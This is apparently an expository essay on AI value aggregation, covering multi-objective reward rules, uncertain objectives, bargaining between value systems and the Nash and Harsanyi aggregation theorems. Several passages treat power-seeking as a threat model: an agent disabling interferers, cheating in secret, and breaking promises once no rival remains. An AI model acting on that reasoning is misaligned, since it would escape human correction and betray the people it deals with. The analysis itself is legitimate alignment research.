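After 5,000 episodes of learning, the best new rule and the threshold rule performed almost equally well, but they differed in how many mistakes they made along the way. The table shows average scores during learning, where higher is better, first with the original rewards and then with the performance reward multiplied by 100. The saturating rule uses 1 − e<sup>−x</sup> for positive scores too, so no objective can contribute more than 1.

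| Task | Soft maximin | Threshold rule | Saturating rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 5.57 → 5.38 | 2.55 → 2.04 | 4.61 → −16.27 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.44 → 27.11 | 26.40 → 27.41 | 18.07 → 1.88 |
| Box | 11.06 → 10.86 | 10.91 → 9.90 | 10.55 → −1.71 |
| Doors | 4.31 → 4.94 | 4.51 → 4.01 | 3.20 → −27.93 |

The soft maximin rule worked well when performance rewards were inflated, but the saturating rule worked very badly, which suggests that a ceiling alone may not be enough to make an objective safe. When the researchers multiplied the alignment reward by 100 instead, soft maximin fell to −4.33 in the breakable bottles task, and no rule was best throughout. The tasks were also very simple, with only two objectives.

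The choice of units can change the system's decision. In the example with two plans, if the designers measured suffering in units ten times as large, the −3 would become −0.3 and the system would choose the plan that causes suffering. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adjusting each objective to its usual range. They also worry that with dozens of objectives, almost any action will do badly on one of them, so the agent may always choose to do nothing. They propose that the agent ask a human for help in such cases.

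*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a threshold rule to language models. While a model generates text, the method optimises for one main objective and requires only acceptable levels of the others. It outperformed standard methods in comparisons judged by GPT-4, though someone still has to set those levels.

### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley doubts that any choice of units or thresholds can be right. He starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, many of them by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Suppose a thousand people have excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100. Raising them to 101 and adding a million people with lives barely worth living, at 1, does not seem to make the world worse. Bringing everyone to 2 instead seems at least as good, since welfare is equal and the total is higher. Raising everyone to 3 is clearly better. These steps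 imply that about a million people with poor lives are better than the original thousand. Yet many people also believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Each of the four judgements is attractive, but no consistent ranking of outcomes satisfies them all. A system with an ordinary objective has such a ranking, so it must violate at least one. Eckersley argues that learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because the people giving it also hold the conflicting judgements. Some philosophers reply that one of the judgements is mistaken, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that answer into a powerful system while experts and the public disagree about which one to give up.

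He proposes making the objective uncertain. In one version, the system can treat two outcomes as impossible to compare. In another, it assigns a probability to one outcome being better than the other. At least one of the four judgements must be false in any consistent ranking, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 100%, and at least one of those probabilities is 25% or higher. The system could act when one option is clearly the likeliest to be best, and otherwise ask for supervision.

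Eckersley also conjectures that uncertainty would make powerful systems less dangerous. An agent that is sure of an open-ended objective has a reason to disable anyone who might interfere. An unsure one, he suggests, would tolerate others unless they threatened a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and work on power-seeking gives some reason for doubt. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider a Pac-Man who can die at once or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. Most ways of ranking the three endings favour survival, and so does picking an ending at random, because two of the three endings require it. An agent that doesn't know which objective is right may likewise want to keep its options open, and controlling resources would help it do so. However, Turner and Tadepalli's theorems count possible settings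 of a decision procedure and don't establish which settings training will produce.

### Who sets the limits

The happiness faction could adopt most of these designs without asking anyone else. It would choose the ceiling, write the list of forbidden acts, decide whose behaviour counts as ordinary and set the units for suffering. The preservationists might do quite well out of its choices. But if they came to care more about a reef than about the temples, a constraint that protected the temples would stay the same, and they would have no standing to change it. Downside-focused people also object that constraints like Ronnie's forbid a system to cause harm but do not require it to prevent any.

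Barrington argues that a small number of engineers have no right to build technology that would destroy other people's lives and communities. He also notes that societies do not let elected officials maximise value without constraint. The same reasoning counts against letting those engineers write the constraints by themselves.

Some versions of these designs include other people's judgements or preferences. Eckersley would like uncertain objectives to come from many people's judgements. Smith and colleagues suggest that each objective in their rule, soft maximin, could represent one person's preferences, which would make it close to a bargaining rule. Its zero point, the value of taking no action, works rather like the disagreement point in bargaining. The designers would still have to decide whose preferences to include and how to put them on a common scale.

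## When a maximiser has its own reasons to compromise

A maximiser of X may spare a temple even if its designers set no ceiling on X and forbade it nothing. It will do so if it expects more X from leaving the temple alone, as it may well if people who love the temple could obstruct the maximiser.

Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists are in this position, so both prefer a compromise worth 60 to an even fight worth 50. Each side loses least from its first concessions. Tomasik illustrates this with a formula in which the ecologists' score is 100 minus a hundredth of the square of the welfarists' score. Raising the welfarists' score from 0 to 10 lowers the ecologists' score by one point, because the welfarists can start with termites and cockroaches. Raising it from 90 to 100 lowers the ecologists' score by 19 points, because only the large, majestic animals are left. If the two sides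 stop where their scores are equal, each gets about 62.

### Buying out the painful algorithm

The same reasoning could lead a system that cares only about X to reduce suffering. Tomasik compares suffering in useful computations to pollution, and suggests that people who want to prevent it could give up stars and planets they might otherwise have controlled, in exchange for others using slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer.

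The maximiser in the earlier example gets 110 X from the painful algorithm or 100 X from the painless one. Suppose a group of suffering reducers has probability p of taking control from it. If they won, they would leave the computers off to avoid any risk of suffering. Without a deal, the maximiser can expect 110(1 − p) X.

If the maximiser agrees to run everything painlessly and the reducers give up their challenge, it gets 100 X for certain. This is better for the maximiser once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. The reducers also gain, because suffering falls to zero.

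If p is only 1%, the maximiser can expect 108.9 X without a deal. It loses 0.1 X for each 1% of the computing that it converts to the painless algorithm, so it would agree to convert at most 11%. The reducers would accept anything above 1%, because a fight would lower expected suffering by 1%. Where they settle between 1% and 11% depends on how the two sides divide the gains.

In general, reducers with a chance p of winning a fight can get the maximiser to convert up to 11p of the computing, because the maximiser would lose 110 X by losing the fight and only 10 X by converting everything. If the painful algorithm were only 0.1% more productive, a chance of about 0.1% would be enough to get all the computing converted. If it were twice as productive, the reducers would need an even chance. Bargaining therefore protects best against cruelty that adds little productivity. It also works more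 gradually than a suffering term in the objective, which has no effect until its weight passes a threshold.

The result depends heavily on what the reducers would do if they won. If they would run the painless algorithm and produce 100 X, the maximiser would lose much less by their winning. The maximiser would then convert no more than a share p of the computing, which is no better for the reducers than fighting. So the reducers have a reason to say they would switch everything off even if they wouldn't, which comes close to extortion.

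Fighting is usually destructive, which makes a deal more attractive. If a fight would destroy 5% of the computing regardless of who won, a side with a 1% chance of winning could negotiate the conversion of up to 65% of it. Tomasik similarly points out that two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows could take 50 each and avoid getting hurt.

Seals and states fight anyway. Tomasik suggests this may be because the two sides disagree about who would win, and because each has an incentive to mislead the other about its strength. Suppose fighting destroys nothing, and the maximiser thinks the reducers have a 1% chance of winning while the reducers think they have a 15% chance. The maximiser will convert at most 11% of the computing and the reducers will refuse anything under 15%, so they fight.

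### Repeated dealings and reputation

Much cooperation involves no explicit deal. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik imagines a fair for altruists where two clubs promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi. Each club thinks the other's editor is harmful, and counts a sign-up for the rival as half as bad as a sign-up for itself is good. A club brings in 10 sign-ups for itself and 10 for its rival if it helps organise the fair, or 15 for itself and none for its rival if it works on its own booth instead.

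If both clubs help with the organising, each gets 20 sign-ups and a score of 10. If both work on their booths, each gets 15 sign-ups and a score of 7.5. If only one helps, it scores −2.5 and the other scores 20. A club scores 10 points more by working on its booth, whatever its rival does, but both clubs score less when they both work on their booths than when they both help. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

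The calculation changes if there will be another fair next year. Suppose a club that refuses to help never gets help from its rival again. It gains 10 points this year and loses 2.5 at each fair after that, so it comes out ahead by refusing only if there will be fewer than four later fairs.

Tomasik adds that other groups hear how a club behaves and may choose their partners accordingly. Cooperation also strengthens norms that benefit everyone. He quotes an account of how scores of reluctant states joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1980s and 1990s, as giving up nuclear weapons became the mark of a good international citizen. And people tend to feel grateful and loyal even when they have nothing more to gain, which makes them safer to help.

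Tomasik accepts that being nice doesn't always work. The other side may cheat and get away with it, and cooperation is harder to sustain among many parties than between two. He gives the example of President Obama, who in his view repeatedly tried to compromise with Republicans and made concessions for nothing in return. Negotiating and checking also take effort, and it can be hard to tell whether a government has made a concession or done what it was going to do anyway. If deals were perfectly reliable, it would make sense to help whenever the other side gained more than the helper lost, because the other side could make up the loss and share the remaining gain. Since they aren't, Tomasik recommends helping only when the helper gives up little, and he offers no formula for how little.

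These reasons apply to a maximiser only while it expects to keep needing other people. If it will have no rivals after three more rounds, it does better to stop cooperating now. Tomasik describes the race to build the first artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma played once, although the parties will deal with each other many times along the way. He also advises against cheating in secret, mainly because people get caught. A system much better than any human at hiding things would have less reason to follow that advice.

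### When there is nothing to gain

Some pairs of value systems gain nothing from compromise itself, however long they interact. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser has twice as much power as a staple maximiser, both have values that are linear in resources, and steel made into one product can't be used for the other. The paperclip maximiser can fight for a two-thirds chance of all the steel or accept two-thirds of it for certain. Tomasik points out that it values these options equally, and that the staple maximiser likewise values a one-third chance of all the steel the same as a certain third. Settling would benefit them only by saving any steel that fighting would destroy.

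An agent with increasing returns would prefer fighting to compromise. Tomasik imagines one that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. With all the matter in the reachable universe, M, it could build a brain worth M². A compromise that gave it half the matter would produce a brain worth only M²/4, while a fight with an even chance of winning everything would be worth M²/2 on average. He thinks such agents are rare.

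Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. Someone who wants one immortal copy of herself, and perhaps a few backups, gets almost everything she wants from a tiny share of the universe. She would gladly trade a one-in-a-million chance of winning the whole universe for a guaranteed computer to run on. The trade works like insurance, where only one side has to be averse to risk. Losing a house hurts a homeowner far more than it hurts an insurer, so both gain from the policy.

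The X maximiser values resources linearly but can still gain from compromise, because its aim and the reducers' aim are not mutually exclusive. A unit of computing that runs the painless algorithm produces nearly as much X as before and also does what the reducers want. Two factions with linear values can also trade if they need different materials. In another of Tomasik's examples, one faction needs stars to power simulations of happy lives and the other needs iron-rich planets to make paperclips. If they fought at even odds, each could expect to get half of what it needs. If the first had no use for planets and the second had no use for stars, a trade could give each everything it needs.

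### Satiable values and shared goods

Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this reasoning to the far future. Suppose most people want a future much like common-sense ideas of utopia, and a minority wants as much total welfare as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine, because the majority's values are satiable and one galaxy is enough to satisfy them.

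A happiness maximiser with the resources of many galaxies could satisfy the preservationists with an even smaller sacrifice, by leaving the Earth alone. The downside-focused designers would be harder to satisfy. A galaxy of their own would do little for them if the maximiser filled the others with painful algorithms, since suffering is just as bad wherever it happens. They want the maximiser to change its methods everywhere, and the amount of happiness lost by doing so depends on how much more productive the painful methods are.

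Two groups can also use the same resources to produce what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a "hybrid good". If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. Tomasik gives a similar example in which a new design allows paperclips to fit inside staples. The staple maximiser can then offer to include paperclips if it gets more than its one-third share of the steel.

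In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful about trade between two value systems that are linear in resources and give the distant future as much weight as the present. People who held either one would want to fill the universe with whatever produces the most value per unit of energy, and the ideal arrangement under one system is unlikely to have much value under the other. Having similar values can even reduce the gains from trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care above all about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because no act of worship would satisfy both her and Bob.

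Wealth may make such conflicts more common. Most people first want things like food, comfort and safety, which a limited amount of money can buy. Someone a billion times richer would spend nearly all their money on wants that never run out. Those wants may be altruistic, but Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a person could also want ever more shrines to himself. They infer that the timing of a bargain matters. People who might settle today for the things they need most could, once very rich, want more of everything without limit.

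Because linear value systems gain so little from each other, each system's share of the future depends mostly on the power it starts with. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were such an altruist, altruists would make up about one in a hundred of the people competing for the galaxies.

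Some people also refuse to trade things they hold sacred. Tomasik cites research in which offers of money made people less willing to compromise on sacred things, though they were more willing to give up one sacred thing for another. A maximiser that offered preservationists cash for a temple might therefore do worse than one that offered to restore a ruined temple elsewhere.

### Once the maximiser has won

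When nobody can challenge the maximiser, p is zero and the maximiser has no reason to convert any of its computing. A system in full control has nobody to trade with, and it may have little reason to keep the promises it made while gaining power.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could make contracts impossible to break, which would let the parties settle everything in advance. Tomasik also thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before anyone sends out self-replicating probes, but he is less sure that the agreement would last. Sending a message between the centre and the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, our local group of galaxy clusters, and getting a reply would take 110 million years. If a distant galaxy destroyed the inspectors sent to check on it, the others might never be able to prove it. He suggests that factions could keep each other in check if every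 galaxy contained a mixture of them, but worries that their goals would drift over billions of years.

### Cooperation with agents it will never meet

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, describes a reason to cooperate that could still apply after every rival has been defeated. He starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each choose either to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or to defect, which gives the defector $5. If everyone defects, each gets $5. If everyone cooperates, each gets $38. But a lone defector among cooperators gets $43, and with the others' choices held fixed, a player always gets $5 more by defecting.

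Now suppose that the other nineteen players are exact copies of you in the same situation. They will do whatever you do, so you will get $38 if you cooperate and $5 if you don't, and Oesterheld thinks you should cooperate. Your choice is evidence of what the copies choose, even though it doesn't cause their choice, because the same reasoning produces both. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds "superrationality".

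Oesterheld adds that the universe is probably enormous, or one of many, with vast numbers of civilisations that can never affect each other. Some of their inhabitants will reason about decisions much as we do but want different things, and some will care about what happens in places they can't reach. If we do something for their values here when it requires little sacrifice from us, that is evidence that they do the same for ours.

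In his simplest model, many agents always make the same decision. Each can either gain one amount for its own values or give another amount to each of k randomly chosen agents. If everyone gives, each agent can expect to receive from k others. Giving is therefore better whenever k times the amount given to each recipient exceeds the amount kept, so an agent in this model should not prioritise its own values.

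The painful algorithm shows how this could affect a system with no rivals. Suppose there are many distant regions, each with 100 units of computing controlled by a single system. Most of these systems maximise X, but a share q only minimise suffering and leave their computers off. If the systems don't cooperate, the average region produces 110(1 − q) X. If they all run the painless algorithm, every region produces 100 X without suffering. An X maximiser that values X everywhere prefers the second outcome once q exceeds 1/11, the same threshold as before. It would give up 10 X in its own region because its choice is evidence that the suffering minimisers elsewhere are producing X instead of leaving their computers off.

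### What the argument assumes

The argument works only for agents whose values meet several conditions. Oesterheld says an agent must care about outcomes, including those in places it cannot influence. A system that values only paperclips on Earth gains nothing from paperclips in another galaxy. Other agents must also be able to work out roughly what it wants and provide it. He imagines a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who value only new mathematical discoveries. Helping them would be nearly impossible, because they would probably already have found anything we could prove.

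Superrationality also requires gains to share, so, like ordinary trade, it can't help two linear value systems that compete for the same steel. It gives an agent a reason to help others only if they reason in the same way, so animals and other beings that can suffer but don't reason this way would benefit only if some of the agents who do cared about them.

Many philosophers reject this reasoning from the start. Causal decision theory judges an act only by its effects, and since nothing we do can affect the distant agents, it gives us no reason to help them. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers gave the causal theory's answer to a well-known puzzle of this sort and about 20% gave the rival answer. Specialists in decision theory favoured the causal answer more strongly. He finds their arguments unconvincing but concedes that no experiment could settle the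 disagreement. For example, if you won money by cooperating with your copy, a causal theorist would say that the copy was going to cooperate anyway and that you would have won more by defecting.

Even a system that accepted the reasoning would have to believe that distant agents were similar enough to it. In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), Armstrong warns that the argument breaks down when agents are not identical, or are not known to be. Agents who differ can disagree about who should get most of the gains, which turns the decision into a negotiation. Oesterheld replies that if our cooperating makes each of a billion agents only 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators.

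Large numbers don't help if agents that reason alike also tend to share values. Suppose the X maximiser's choice is ten times stronger evidence about other X maximisers than about suffering minimisers. Cooperating would then mostly be evidence that other X maximisers were giving up X too, and the threshold for q would rise from 1/11 to a half. Oesterheld plausibly argues that people can use the same decision theory to pursue almost any goal, but this doesn't establish how strongly their decisions are linked.

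Information about the other players also weakens the link. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who is nearly always right tells you that 18 of the other 19 players have defected. Your own choice is then almost no further evidence of what they did, so you may as well defect, and so may everyone else who hears a similar report. Oesterheld's remedy is to commit to cooperating before hearing any such report. People often have this kind of information about each other, which is one reason he thinks superrationality matters little on Earth. When Hofstadter tried a version of the game on twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen defected.

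People also know very little about what distant civilisations want. Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either, and the variety on Earth suggests that other values are just as common. A harder problem is that if the universe contains infinitely many agents, it is unclear how to compare the total value of two outcomes. Oesterheld expects, but does not show, that a solution would leave most of his conclusions intact.

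*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the idea as a bargaining problem in which each agent is unsure what the others value. An agent that is certain everyone else shares its values has nobody to trade with. As an agent assigns a lower probability to others having different values, it expects help from fewer agents, and each of them does less for it in the compromise. If returns to resources diminish like a square root, halving that probability cuts the gains to roughly a quarter. The gains shrink more slowly with logarithmic returns, which diminish faster.

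Treutlein also finds that a compromise among everyone can be unstable, because some of the agents might do better by cooperating only with each other. And since the agents don't negotiate, it is unclear what should count as the disagreement point. An agent could use the outcome where everyone pursues their own values, but Treutlein shows that sometimes, for every compromise that improves on this outcome for everyone, some group could do better by breaking away.

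If the argument works, Oesterheld thinks that getting an AI's decision theory right may be among the most valuable things altruists can work on. He thinks designers would still have to worry about the AI's values. If a million equally powerful civilisations joined the compromise, each civilisation's choice of values would have a millionth of the influence over each of the million resulting AIs, which adds up to as much influence as full control over one AI. He also suggests that if the attempt to give an AI human values fails, it should fall back on values that are easy to trade with.

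## How a bargaining rule chooses an outcome

Two parties that both want a deal can still disagree about which deal to make. Suppose the deep ecologists in Tomasik's example have an 80% chance of beating the animal welfarists, so that without a deal the ecologists can expect 80 and the welfarists 20. Under his formula, a compromise that gives the welfarists u can give the ecologists at most v = 100 − u²/100. If the welfarists get 20, the ecologists get 96 and take all the gains from trade. If the welfarists get about 44.7, the ecologists get 80 and gain nothing. Both sides prefer any deal between these two to a fight.

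Tomasik points out that any of these compromises could be stable. If the ecologists insist on 95, the welfarists do best to accept the 22 or so that remains, because demanding more would ruin the deal. But the welfarists could just as well insist on 44 and leave the ecologists with slightly more than 80.

Given any feasible set of paired scores (u, v) and any disagreement point (d₁, d₂), a bargaining rule picks one pair from the set as the outcome.

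### Nash's rule

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, whose paper *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) considers two rational people who have equal bargaining skill and know each other's preferences. He assumed that if two deals are possible, so is a lottery between them, which makes the feasible set convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). He also assumed that neither person's score can rise without limit.

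Nash didn't model the offers and counter-offers. He set out conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable rule should satisfy:

- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties gain equally.
- Units don't matter. One person's utility scale has no natural unit, so multiplying all of that person's scores by ten should not change the deal.
- If the parties would choose a certain deal from a large set, they would still choose it after some of the other deals became unavailable. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

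Only one rule satisfies all four conditions. It picks the feasible outcome that maximises (u − d₁)(v − d₂), the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. This outcome is the Nash bargaining solution.

In the 80–20 case, the product is (u − 20)(20 − u²/100). It reaches its maximum where 3u² − 40u − 2000 = 0, which gives u = 33.3 and v = 88.9. The welfarists gain 13.3 and the ecologists gain 8.9. Tomasik's table goes up in steps of two points, so he puts the answer at about 34 and 88. The ecologists still end up with far more than the welfarists, because equal bargaining skill does not cancel the ecologists' better odds in a fight.

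This example shows how Nash's proof works. The scores can be rescaled so that each side's gain at the Nash point, 13.3 for the welfarists and 8.9 for the ecologists, counts as 1. No feasible deal then has gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between such a deal and the Nash point would have a higher product of gains than the Nash point. The real deals therefore all fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which gains also never add up to more than 2. From that set, the parties would have to choose a gain of 1 each, by symmetry and Pareto optimality. That deal is also in the real set, so by independence they would choose it there too.

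Nash illustrates the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter nine objects but have no money. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18. But the gains would then be 14 and 4, and their product would fall from 60 to 56. The rule therefore selects the trade with the slightly smaller total, in which Jack gets more.

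### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

The independence axiom can have odd results. Suppose the happiness faction and the preservationists each get nothing without a deal. They can choose total victory for either side (worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser), a compromise worth 75 to each, or any lottery among these. Nash's rule picks the compromise. Then somebody invents a new compromise worth 100 to the happiness faction and 70 to the preservationists. Nash's rule now picks the new compromise, so the preservationists get less than they did before it was available.

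Under Nash's rule, the new compromise lowers the preservationists' score from 75 to 70, even though they could now have at least as much as before for any score the happiness faction gets. For example, a lottery with a 75% chance of the new compromise and a 25% chance of total victory for the preservationists would be worth 75 to the happiness faction and 77.5 to the preservationists. Nash's rule instead picks the new compromise outright, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75.

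Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms that also leads to a unique rule. They replaced independence with monotonicity, which requires that if the possibilities improve for one party at every score the other might get, that party must not end up worse off. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept. In the example, each side gets 75 before the invention and about 76.9 after it.

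One oddity of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is that deals nobody will choose can affect the result. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 points and the rule would split them equally. If one party can no longer get more than 50, the equal split is still available, but the rule now gives that party only about 33.

In the 80–20 case, the two rules produce nearly the same outcome. The welfarists could gain at most 24.7 and the ecologists at most 16. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each group about 55% of its maximum gain, which brings the welfarists' score to 33.5 and the ecologists' to 88.8.

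Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give less to a party whose wants are easier to satisfy. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 stars and get none without a deal. The first party's utility rises in proportion to its stars, while the second's rises with the square root of its stars. Nash's rule gives the first party 67 stars and the second 33. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 62 and 38. The second party has diminishing returns, so it gets most of what it wants from its first few stars and has more to lose if the talks fail. It therefore settles for less. Someone who thinks a party with modest wants deserves at least an equal share will find both rules unfair.

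### Adding the scores

In the 80–20 case, the ecologists would refuse a machine that maximised the total, u + v, instead of bargaining. The total is highest at u = 50 and v = 75, where it reaches 125, compared with 122.2 at the Nash point, but the ecologists can expect 80 without a deal.

The plain sum also depends on the units. If the welfarists doubled all their scores, so that total victory scored 200 instead of 100, their preferences would be the same. But the machine would then maximise 2u + v, in the original units, and give the welfarists everything. Nash's rule would choose the same deal as before, because doubling one party's scores doubles every product.

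The table shows what each rule does in the 80–20 case, in the original units.

| Rule | Welfarists | Ecologists |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 20 | 80 |
| Nash | 33.3 | 88.9 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 33.5 | 88.8 |
| Plain sum | 50 | 75 |
| Plain sum, with the welfarists' scores doubled | 100 | 0 |

### Whether a bargained design is still a maximiser

A machine that follows Nash's rule maximises a single number, the Nash product. When both parties are gaining, any further gain for either raises the product, so the objective is monotone. The argument about overriding therefore still applies to anything that no party values, such as temples if neither the ecologists nor the welfarists care about them.

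Maximising the product of the parties' gains protects a party that is doing badly, which maximising their sum does not. If one party gains nothing, the product is zero however much the other gains. Doubling a small gain counts for as much as doubling a large one, so raising one party's gain from 1 to 2 offsets halving the other's from 20 to 10.

A machine that maximises a weighted sum of the parties' scores can choose the same deal as one that multiplies their gains. In the 80–20 case, maximising 0.4u + 0.6v, where u is the welfarists' score and v the ecologists', also gives the welfarists 33.3 and the ecologists 88.9. At that point, one more point for the welfarists takes two-thirds of a point from the ecologists, and with these weights the gain and the loss cancel exactly. The weights are inversely proportional to the parties' gains. The welfarists gain one and a half times as much from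 the deal as the ecologists, so each of their points counts for two-thirds as much. Someone who saw only the outcome could not tell which rule the machine had used.

The two machines might behave differently if circumstances changed. Suppose the sides discover they can halve what the ecologists lose from each compromise by pooling their knowledge, so that v = 100 − u²/200. A fight would still leave the loser with nothing, so the disagreement point stays at 20 and 80. The machine with fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would move to about 66.7 for the welfarists and 77.8 for the ecologists, who would then get less than the 80 they could expect from a fight. A machine that applied Nash's rule again would move to about 43.8 and 90.4, leaving both sides better off than before the discovery.

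### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi argued that a weighted sum is the only acceptable way to combine people's preferences. His theorem, in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), starts from two assumptions. The first is that each person, and whoever judges on behalf of the group, ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility. The second, a Pareto condition, is that a prospect at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that the judge must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

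Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the reasoning with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0 on each person's scale. Ann could get an apple, which is somewhere in between for her, and Bob could get a strawberry, which is somewhere in between for him. Compare two ways of using a coin toss:

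- Heads, Ann gets the apple and Bob gets the strawberry. Tails, both get coconuts.
- Heads, Ann gets the apple and Bob gets a coconut. Tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets the strawberry.

Suppose a coin flip decides which fruit Ann and Bob get. In the first arrangement, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them each a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both arrangements, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Since neither has a reason to prefer one arrangement, the Pareto condition makes the two equally good. If two coconuts count as zero overall, the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry must therefore equal the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut plus the value of giving Ann a coconut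 and Bob a strawberry.

The judge uses weights to compare the two people. Suppose giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut is worth 0.5 overall, and so is the reverse, so each person has a weight of 0.5. If the apple scores 0.6 for Ann and the strawberry scores 0.5 for Bob, giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. The theorem proves that such weights exist but doesn't determine their values. Harsanyi thought that whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements depends on how much factual information is available about the people.

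Someone who cares about equality may reject the step with the coin, because Ann and Bob always end up equally well off under the first arrangement, while one of them always does better under the second. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that some philosophers accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but not for gambles. Others reject part of expected utility theory, especially its independence axiom (which is different from Nash's). For example, if Ann and Bob both want the only banana, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to Ann, but a weighted sum with equal weights rates the two options as equally good.

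Harsanyi's results were at first acclaimed as pathbreaking, but the economist Amartya Sen later criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). One common objection, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, is that the utility numbers represent how people rank gambles and may not measure how well their lives go. This matters less for two nations that only want a shared machine to act on their preferences. But it does mean that giving everyone a weight of one does not guarantee equal treatment, as the example of the doubled scores showed.

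The online post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that serves humanity's extrapolated wishes. It argues that an AI with consistent preferences could make a choice that everyone thinks is worse than an available alternative, unless it maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. Adding a separate term for equality, for example, would carry this risk.

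Nash's rule is open to the same criticism. Suppose neither party gets anything without a deal, and the machine can either give each party 4 or toss a coin to decide who gets 9 and who gets 1. Both parties prefer the coin toss, because it gives each of them 5 on average. But if the machine scores final outcomes by the product of the gains, it will choose the equal split, since 4 × 4 is 16 and 9 × 1 is 9. If it multiplies expected gains instead, it will choose the coin toss, which scores 25. Once the coin has landed, however, the same calculation favours the equal split, so the machine has a reason to go back on the result.

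The parties can avoid this problem by using the bargaining rule only once, to choose a policy for the machine, and then making the machine follow it. A machine with fixed, equal weights would stick to the policy in this case, because 9 + 1 is more than 4 + 4 whoever wins the toss.

### Mixing policies at random

Critch proves a more general connection between deals and weights. He assumes that the machine can choose at random between policies before it starts, and then follow the chosen policy from then on. A policy is then Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. (If one of the weights is zero, this holds only in a weaker sense, because the machine is then indifferent to gains for that party.)

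The random choice is essential because, without it, a policy can be Pareto optimal even though no weighted sum picks it. Suppose there are only three policies: one is worth 100 to Alice and 0 to Bob, another is worth 0 to Alice and 100 to Bob, and the third is worth 40 to each. With weights of one half each, the third policy scores 40 and the others score 50. With unequal weights, one of the others scores even higher, so no weighted sum picks the third. Without randomisation, the third policy is still Pareto optimal, since switching to either of the others would make Alice or Bob worse off. If the machine can toss a coin between the other two policies, each party can expect 50, and the third policy is no longer Pareto optimal.

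In general, mixing policies makes the set of achievable expected scores convex. Every point on the outer edge of a convex set lies on a straight line that has the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

Any bargain that wastes nothing is also the best policy by some weighted sum, which narrows the difference between maximising and bargaining. The two designs still differ in where the weights come from and in whether a party can end up below its disagreement point. A designer who fixes the weights by ethical argument may leave someone worse off than they would be without a deal. Nash's rule never does this when a deal that benefits both parties is available, because it derives the weights from the disagreement point and the feasible set. In the 80–20 case, both sides prefer the deal to a fight if the welfarists' weight is between about 0.29 and 0.47, but not if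 the weights are equal.

Weights alone sometimes do not determine a deal. Suppose the paperclip maximiser has twice the power of the staple maximiser, and a fight would destroy a tenth of the steel. Without a deal, they can expect 60% and 30% of the steel. Nash's rule divides the tenth that a deal saves equally, for shares of 65% and 35%. A machine with equal weights would rank every division equally, including one that gave all the steel to the paperclip maximiser. If the paperclip maximiser's weight were 0.51, the machine would give it all the steel. Critch acknowledges this problem and suggests changing the parties' utility functions very slightly so that the feasible set has a curved edge. Each point on the edge would then have its own weights.

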